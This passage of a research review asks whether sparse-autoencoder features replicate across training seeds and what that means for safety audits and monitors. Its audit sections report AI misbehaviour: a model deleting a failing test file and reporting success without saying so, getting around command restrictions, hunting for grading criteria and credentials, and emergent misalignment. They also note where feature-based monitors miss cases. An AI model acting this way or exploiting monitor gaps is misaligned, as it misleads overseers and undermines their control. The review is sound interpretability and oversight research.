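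Brzozowski and Chung report that aligned training improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead features. They also found that TopK dictionaries with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B agreed more closely between seeds throughout training. They plotted this agreement as nearest-neighbour similarity and did not compare codes. Part of the gain in agreement may come from having fewer dead features in the average.

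The runs had different seeds, but Brzozowski and Chung do not describe checking that the dictionaries were unrelated before training. They argue that initialization does not explain the effect because the gap between the methods opens early and then widens. It would be more convincing to measure similarity before the first training step, when both methods should score about 0.1, the chance level for dictionaries of this size. They knew about the problem, since they had exposed the shared starting point in the archetypal SAEs.

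*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* penalizes the squared weights of the encoder and decoder, but in practice this shrinks only the encoder because the decoder directions have a fixed length of 1. With the penalty, the seeds shared about 35% of the surviving features, but most features died. The encoder and decoder of each run start out pointing the same way, but this does not align separate runs with each other. The test for whether a feature is shared includes the encoder weights, so it gives some indirect evidence about codes, though the study did not compare codes on actual inputs.

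The study also tested steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A language model judged that the text moved towards the feature's concept in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. However, only 185 of the 300 features sampled from the penalized SAE had a valid explanation, compared with all 300 from the ordinary one. The 13.0% excludes the 115 features without a valid explanation, and counting them as failures would reduce it to 8.0%.

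### One code for each activation

Two ICA runs that find the same components must also produce the same codes. ICA never has more components than dimensions, and the components are linearly independent, so each activation has only one code, computed with a single matrix multiplication. However, the codes are not strictly sparse.

Liu and Han got ICA to converge on more layers of GPT-2 Small mainly by scaling every activation to length 1, which keeps a few very large ones from dominating the fit. The scaling alone raised the number of layers that passed the strict convergence test from 2 of 12 to 8. If fewer than 95% of the components stop changing, they halve the number of components and try again.

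They call the resulting fits stable, but one fit's convergence doesn't show that another starting point would lead to the same components. It also isn't good evidence that there were enough data. With only 1,000 rescaled activations, barely more than the model's 768 dimensions, 9 layers passed the strict test, compared with 8 with a million. Repeated fits from different starting points and on resampled activations, as in Icasso, would better test whether the components are reproducible.

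## Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

Researchers ablate a feature to learn what it does or to change the network's behaviour. If the matching feature from another training run has a different effect, the result depends partly on which sparse autoencoder (SAE) they used. Similar directions and codes make similar effects likely but don't guarantee them, because later layers also process the change. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026), Karl Li compared the effects directly in two vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a set of vectors.

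### The output test

Li's test works on two SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds.

1. Match their features one-to-one by decoder direction.
2. Ablate a feature of the first SAE on every token at that layer. Run the later layers and record the change in the encoder's output, δ.
3. Go back to the original activations, ablate the matched feature of the second SAE in the same way, and record the change δ′.
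4. Add up the squared differences over a set of images and divide by the squared size of the first effect:

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the first effect. ε is 1 if ablating the matched feature changes nothing, and 2 if its effect is as large as the first but at right angles to it.

The error depends on which feature comes first. If the second feature's effect points the same way as the first's but is half as large, the error is 0.25 and the pair just passes. If the order is reversed, the error is 1.

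Li first checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. All 640 pairs passed when the copy had its features reordered and rescaled without changing what they add to the activations. No pairs passed when the copy kept every decoder direction but had its encoder rows shuffled among the features. An SAE and its shuffled copy have a PW-MCC of 1, so even perfect agreement between dictionaries does not show that removing matched features has the same effect.

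### Between 12% and 70% of pairs pass

The experiment used DINOv2 and SigLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and texts. Both have twelve layers. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the same 4,000 photographs. The seeds changed the starting weights and the data order, so unlike the archetypal SAEs, these did not share a starting dictionary. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each one with its match in the other four, which gives 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting. The test used 500 other photographs.

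| Setting | Features per SAE | Active features per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

One cosine compares the decoder directions, and the other compares the encoder rows. Li chose the tolerance of 0.25, but the order of the settings doesn't depend on it. The shares are 7.5%, 34% and 61% at a tolerance of 0.1, and 16%, 46% and 75% at 0.5. The results were also similar on 500 new images and when Li compared only the single vector that a classifier or search system would use.

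Before these tests, Li developed the method on layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary of 6,144 features, and 41% of pairs passed. With a dictionary half that size, 70% passed. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

Some features replicate much more reliably than others. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs, and they account for 200 of the 304 passing pairs. If every pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, fewer than one feature would pass with all four on average.

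Almost no control pairs passed:

- None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder.
- One of 5,120 pairs passed when the second SAE had learned from random Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations. Li ran this control in two settings.
- None of the 1,536 pairs per setting passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the sampled features.

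### Replacing one feature with several

A feature that fails the test might still exist in the second SAE as several smaller features. Li checked for this by trying to replace the original feature in two ways. A greedy search added up to eight features from the second SAE, one at a time, as long as each brought the total closer to the original feature's contribution. Ridge regression, a form of linear fitting, combined all the features of the second SAE with fixed weights.

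| Setting | Single match | Greedy search | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

Neither method helped much. Across the three settings, only 17 of the 3,814 pairs with at least one cosine of 0.7 or less passed with ridge regression. For most of these pairs, the greedy search found no feature worth adding.

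This is good evidence against simple splitting, where the pieces in the second SAE add up to the original feature. It is weaker evidence against Gerasimov and colleagues' idea that two runs choose different axes in a shared subspace. In the earlier example, one run uses east and north as its axes and the other uses north-east and north-west. The weights needed to reproduce the east part of a point from the other run's two contributions differ from point to point, so a combination with fixed weights can fail even though both runs describe the same plane.

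### A cheaper test at the edited layer

The output test requires rerunning the later layers for every ablation. Li also compared what the two features add at the edited layer, which avoids this computation.

Let the first feature have direction d and coefficient zₜ on token t, and let its match have d′ and z′ₜ. Both directions have length 1. The squared difference between their contributions, summed over all tokens, is

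Σ‖z′ₜd′ − zₜd‖² = Σz′ₜ² + Σzₜ² − 2(d · d′) Σzₜz′ₜ

Dividing by the squared size of the first contribution, Σzₜ², gives the layer error:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

- c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions.
- ρ is the cosine similarity of the two lists of coefficients, and is high if the features are active on the same tokens in the same proportions.
- r is the length of the second list of coefficients divided by the length of the first, and shows whether the match is stronger or weaker overall.

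The layer test uses the same limit of 0.25. If two features have equal overall strength (r = 1), a decoder similarity of 0.96 and a ρ of 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.18, and the pair passes. If ρ is 0.90 instead, the error is 0.27, and the pair fails. A small disagreement between codes can therefore make a pair fail even when the decoder directions are nearly the same.

The formula also gives a minimum decoder similarity. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². Since ρ can't exceed 1, the error is always at least 1 − c². For a decoder similarity of 0.7, that is

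1 − 0.7² = 0.51

A pair with this similarity fails the layer test even if its codes match perfectly, because passing requires a decoder similarity of at least 0.87. Doubling the tolerance to 0.5 would lower the requirement only to 0.71. The usual threshold of 0.7, which EleutherAI chose for a different purpose, is therefore too loose for claims about interventions.

In the three settings, no pair passed the output test if either cosine was 0.7 or less, although later layers could in principle shrink the difference enough for such a pair to pass. Many pairs with both cosines above 0.7 also failed, including 208 of 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2.

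The same bound explains why the random-decoder control scored zero. The earlier formula for chance similarity gives a cosine of about 0.15 for the best match among 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, so the layer error is at least 0.98. The control confirms that the test rejects unrelated features, but few were likely to pass anyway.

The sign of c matters too. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a learned feature pointed almost opposite to the true one. The steering code did not account for this and pushed the feature in the wrong direction. The measured effect was exactly zero until the researchers corrected the sign. Anyone who matches features by absolute cosine similarity could make the same mistake.

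### How often the cheap tests are wrong

Li also tried a cosine rule, which predicts a pass if the decoder similarity is at least 0.96 and the encoder similarity is at least 0.71. These thresholds came from the development setting. The table gives the number of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs for this rule, the layer test, and the usual threshold of 0.7 for both cosines.

| Prediction rule | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
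|---|---|---|---|
| Both cosines above 0.7 | 208 | 281 | 226 |
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer test | 34 | 23 | 34 |

All the errors in the first row are pairs that pass the threshold but fail the output test. This is the more serious kind of error, because a researcher would wrongly assume that an edit carries over. Most of the cosine rule's errors are pairs that fail the rule but pass the output test, which only leaves a usable match unused. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the rule missed 53 of the 304 passing pairs.

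The layer test was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting, and it still beat the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the layer test took 0.01 seconds per pair and the output test took 1.08 seconds, not counting the steps they share.

At least one of the errors was more than noise. For one pair from layer 11 of DINOv2, the layer error was 0.18 but the output error was 0.45 on a third set of images that Li had not used before. The later layers had turned a small difference into a large one, which only the output test could detect.

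Li fixed the tolerance, the first two controls, the cosine rule and three comparisons before measuring the three settings. In the first comparison, matched pairs passed more often than control pairs. The second compared how often the output test gave the same result on two halves of the images with how often the cosine rule agreed with the output test. The output test's agreement between halves was higher by the required margin in only one setting, where a single pair made the difference, and in none on new images. The third was meant to check whether passing features keep their meaning, but fewer than one in ten features could be named from the image annotations.

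Li added the layer test, the shuffled matches and the checks on more images and features after scoring these comparisons. The timing doesn't affect the derivation of the layer error, but the layer error's advantage over the cosine rule needs to be confirmed on other networks.

### Small training sets and dense codes

The pass rates may be specific to these SAEs. The 4,000 photographs provided about a million DINOv2 tokens, and training went through them roughly 80 times. A rare feature may have had too few examples for training to determine its direction precisely. But all five SAEs were trained on the same photographs, so they could also have learned the same chance patterns.

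The low share at layer 6 of DINOv2, 12%, may come from the dense codes more than from the layer. Those SAEs had 552 active features per token, far more than the 20 to 160 common in the language-model experiments, and with so many active features there are many ways to divide an activation among them. Li did not train sparser SAEs at that layer to test this.

Li's error ranges come from resampling features while keeping the five SAEs fixed, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with five new SAEs. The output error also sums effects over all images, so a pair can pass even if its two ablations differ greatly on a few of them.

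### Evidence from language models

The minimum decoder similarity follows from geometry, so it also applies to language models, but the pass rates may not. Several studies have tested parts of the question.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, matched features between layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, rather than between seeds. They replaced a feature with its match and measured the effect on text prediction and reconstruction. A bad match for an unimportant feature could pass this test, since the replacement would barely change the model's predictions. Li avoids this problem by dividing by the size of the first effect.

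Features with the same apparent meaning can also differ in how much the model depends on them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to only one token, using 3.9 million features from six models. Ablating such a feature usually made the model less likely to produce its token. But for Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time, which suggests that other features could compensate. Features from Gemma Scope and from BatchTopK SAEs mattered more. These collections differ in much more than their seeds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

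Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, kept the dictionary fixed and changed only the codes. They transferred a group of grammar features between sentences to make Llama 3.1 8B switch between "is" and "are". With the original encoder's codes, this worked for 175 of 304 inputs. When they recalculated the codes and scaled each edit to the same overall length as the original, 11 of those 175 inputs no longer switched, and one other input did. When they instead scaled each edit to change the model's next-token predictions by the same overall amount as the original, all 304 outcomes matched the originals.

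Whether an edit has the same effect on a matched feature can depend on how researchers set the edit's strength. Li chose ablation partly because it has no strength to adjust. But two matched features can differ in strength, and this difference counts as an error in the output test, even if rescaling the second edit would fix it.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training made decoders more similar, while agreement in activity and function lagged behind. As training continues, a rising PW-MCC may therefore overstate how well interventions carry over.

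The closest study to Li's appears to be *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 submission to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it compares several ways of matching features across seeds, including cosine similarity, and evaluates them by the effects of ablating features and substituting one for another.

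## What audits that use features would need to show

OpenAI and Anthropic have used SAE features to investigate unsafe behaviour in their own models. In the accounts discussed here, neither company reports training a second dictionary to check whether the same features would appear. How much this matters depends on whether an auditor concludes that a feature exists and affects the model, that the model has no feature of a certain kind, or that a feature can serve as a monitor or control, because each conclusion needs different evidence.

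### Persona features in GPT-4o

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise in which teams had to discover a language model's hidden objective. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, note that some teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. Their brief account does not mention a second SAE. But anyone with access to the training data can check the finding without an SAE, by reading the documents and judging whether they teach the behaviour.

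Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens. They then applied this SAE to later versions of the model and searched for the features responsible for the misalignment.

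1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, and keep the 40 that produce the most misaligned answers.
3. For each of the 40, find the strongest steering that keeps incoherent answers at or below 10%, and keep the ten features that control misalignment most strongly.

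The strongest feature was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the harmfully trained models.

Wang and colleagues found these features active in several misaligned models, but they used the same SAE each time. This is good evidence that the result holds for different harmful datasets. They do not report whether the features appear in another SAE, so their results don't show whether retraining would produce them again.

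Work without SAEs supports part of the result. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) took the average difference between a model's activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many misaligned models more aligned. This confirms that a single direction can control the behaviour, but not that the toxic persona feature does, because Soligo and colleagues studied a different model.

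*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a later use of the same approach. For each domain, the researchers took the 200 features whose activation rose most and the 200 whose activation fell most, then chose among them by hand after reading their explanations. They favoured features linked to jailbreaks, deception or a mocking tone, and those that ranked high in several domains. Choosing features by their explanations can't replace a stability test, because many well-explained features have no counterpart in another run.

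### Monitoring Claude during training

Anthropic used features on a larger scale for the language model Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's April 2026 system card (a report on its abilities and safety). Researchers trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. They used pairs of contrasting examples to identify features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

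The auditors regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its task. In another, a "security bypass" feature was active while the model got around a restriction on running commands.

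The transcripts confirm what the model did in these cases. To interpret the activations, the researchers also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, but treats a concept as solid evidence when it recurs in the descriptions of many tokens. The analysis includes no check with a second SAE.

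### A feature that exists and matters

A causal test can show that a feature matters even if no other SAE contains it. Wang and colleagues changed GPT-4o's answers by steering it with the toxic persona feature. They used an SAE to choose the direction, but the result is a fact about GPT-4o. Someone who found the same direction by another method could repeat the experiment without an SAE.

The test still needs controls, because any large change to the activations might disrupt the model. Wang and colleagues limited incoherence and compared many candidate features. In experiments on whether Claude behaves differently when it represents a situation as a test, Anthropic also steered with control directions. It derived these from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a sentence about a train arriving and another about a train leaving.

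A causal effect also doesn't establish what a feature means. Wang and colleagues base the name "toxic persona" on evidence that includes the text that activates the feature, the answers the model gives when steered with it, and the words its direction makes more likely. Some of this evidence depends on the encoder, so a feature with the same direction in another SAE could need a different description.

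Retraining the SAE matters more for the claim that the toxic persona feature controls misalignment most strongly. Wang and colleagues compared it only with other features in the same dictionary, and another SAE might contain a stronger one. The list of ten features could also change. Four of them respond to related kinds of sarcasm, and their directions are more similar to each other than those of the other six, so another run might divide them differently. The evidence that the toxic persona direction affects GPT-4o would still hold if the ranking or the list changed.

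### A feature that nobody found

A failed search for a feature can be misleading, as one of Anthropic's transcripts shows. Claude Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The researchers found SAE features related to rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader, although the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens.

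Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. An unlucky seed could also explain why the feature was missing, and training more SAEs, some the same size and some larger, would help distinguish the two explanations. The verbalizer could also be wrong. The task's instructions mentioned a reward, so grading was already part of the context, and the researchers did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behaviour.

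For a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an analysis with a natural language autoencoder, which uses a verbalizer to turn activations into short descriptions. Its account of the analysis mentions no SAE features. The first category of findings it lists is tasks that the model represented as graded. In one of these tasks, an expense audit, the instructions did not mention grading, but the descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient". This finding makes it more plausible that the earlier SAE missed something real, although the two analyses rely on similar tools and could share the same errors.

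If we know the probability p that a feature reappears in a new dictionary, the earlier formula (1 − p)ᴺ gives the chance that N independently trained dictionaries all miss it.

| Reappearance probability | Missed by 1 dictionary | Missed by 3 | Missed by 10 | Dictionaries needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 34% | 3% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
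| 0.05 | 95% | 86% | 60% | 59 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognizes the feature whenever a dictionary contains it, which is optimistic for a dictionary with millions of features. If the auditor recognizes it only half the time, independently in each dictionary, the effective value of p is halved. For a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.3, the chance that a search of ten dictionaries misses it then rises from 3% to 20%.

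Nobody knows the reappearance probability, p, of a feature that has never turned up. Its absence from ten dictionaries is strong evidence that the model lacks it only if p is above about 0.26. If the SAEs are too small to learn the feature, or their training text hardly ever activates it, p may be close to zero and training SAEs with more seeds will barely help. Auditors would then need larger dictionaries, different text or a method that doesn't use SAEs.

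A search can also miss a feature that is in the dictionary. Wang and colleagues repeated their ranking without the 44 test questions, using only the data from the harmful training, as an auditor might have to when the problem is unknown. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd. Four of the other six ranked between 316th and 795th, and two fell outside the top 1,000. An auditor who examined only the top 100 features would have missed six of the ten.

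Tests on models with a known problem can measure how often a search succeeds. Examples include hidden-objective exercises and an experiment in which Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, Wang and colleagues already knew which feature to watch. An auditor who reports finding no feature for a behaviour should be able to cite a similar test in which the same search found a comparable behaviour. Even then, the result covers only behaviours that resemble the planted one.

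### A feature as a monitor or control

A monitor raises an alarm when a feature's coefficient passes a threshold, so it depends on the coefficients as well as the feature's direction. It needs to work on inputs that weren't used to choose the feature or the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested the toxic persona feature on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. In 96% of random pairs, the feature was more active on a jailbreak that asked the model to play a transgressive character than on an ordinary instruction. When those jailbreaks were compared with other kinds of jailbreak instead, the figure was 93%.

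The same feature was a less reliable sign of misalignment in other cases. Training on some human-written datasets led GPT-4o to give misaligned answers while the feature stayed mostly inactive. These models were often incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think their misalignment had a different cause, but a monitor based on this feature alone would still have missed them. When the researchers trained a misaligned model on correct health advice, its misaligned answers almost disappeared, but the feature remained more active than in the original model.

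A company could keep one SAE fixed and test it directly, so that differences between seeds would not change its alarms. If the company later has to replace the SAE, for instance because the language model has changed, the old thresholds and error rates may no longer apply. Wang and colleagues were able to apply an SAE from the base model to its later versions, but they warn that longer training might require other tools.

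The most useful stability test for a monitor would repeat the whole procedure, including feature selection, with a new SAE and compare which transcripts each version flags. Suppose each version flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, with 60 in common. If those 60 include all the seriously concerning transcripts, the monitor may be reliable enough even though many features have no close match in the other SAE. If each version flags different serious cases, an average cosine similarity of 0.8 between their features would not show that the monitor is reliable.

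Using features to control a model requires further tests, because steering can have unexpected effects. Anthropic studied a transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had not been given. Steering away from an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the search, and the model continued the task by ordinary means. Steering towards it also reduced the search, because the model refused to continue more often. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such features increased bad behaviour, while stronger steering reduced it.

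Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed as the model's training continued. A control therefore needs retesting whenever the model or the SAE changes. When only the SAE changes, Li's output test can show whether ablating the matched feature still has the same effect. The company has to test steering separately, at the strengths it intends to use.

### Small average effects and rare behaviour

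One argument for ignoring unstable features is that they seem to matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues' masking test supports this for ordinary text, because removing many unstable features did less damage than removing far fewer stable ones. Someone who wants a short summary of what GPT-2 usually does could reasonably start with the stable features.

An auditor may be looking for something that hardly ever happens. Wang and colleagues want to detect misbehaviour that is "extremely rare", and Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The effect of a feature on average loss is

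average effect = share of tokens on which it is active × average effect on those tokens

Ranking features by average effect can put a rare feature far down the list, even if it controls the behaviour the auditor wants to find. Suppose one feature is active on 1% of tokens, and removing it raises the prediction loss on those tokens by 0.01. Its average effect across all tokens is 0.0001. Another feature is active on one token in a million, but removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, enough to change the model's output completely. Its average effect is 0.000005, a twentieth of the first feature's.

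Prediction loss may also be the wrong measure, because a small change in loss can accompany an important change in behaviour, such as a switch from refusing a request to agreeing to it. Auditors should instead measure how a feature affects the behaviour they care about on inputs where the feature is active.

Song and colleagues found that the least active features were the least similar between runs, so discarding unstable features would also remove rare ones disproportionately. Most of these rare features are probably irrelevant to safety, and many of the unstable features in GPT-2 responded only to fragments of words. Auditors who are short of time therefore have a good reason to examine stable features first, but not to conclude that the remaining features are harmless.

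### Usefulness as the test

A pragmatic researcher might reply that features need to be useful, not unique. Wang and colleagues found that the SAE quickly gave them hypotheses to test and let them make faster progress than simpler methods for finding directions. If a feature leads researchers to a real problem, that problem is still real even if another dictionary lacks the feature.

This reply is convincing when researchers can check the result without relying on the feature, such as by reading a flagged transcript, inspecting the training data or measuring the effect of steering. Song and colleagues similarly accept that, in one-off applied work, researchers with a limited budget may do better to train one SAE for longer or try more settings than to train a second one for comparison. But they want those researchers to list the missing stability check as a limitation.

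The reply is weaker when an audit claims that a behaviour is absent. Reviewing flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not missed cases, so a company could find several real problems with the same features and still not know how many others it had missed. Testing the monitor on planted problems and reviewing random samples of unflagged transcripts would give some idea, although a random sample is unlikely to contain a very rare behaviour.

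One SAE's success also doesn't show that the method will work again. Wang and colleagues call their audit relatively straightforward because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could easily reproduce it and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. Another team that trained its own SAE may or may not find an equally useful feature. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. The natural way to test a claim of usefulness is to repeat the whole audit with several independently trained SAEs and count how often it finds the problem.
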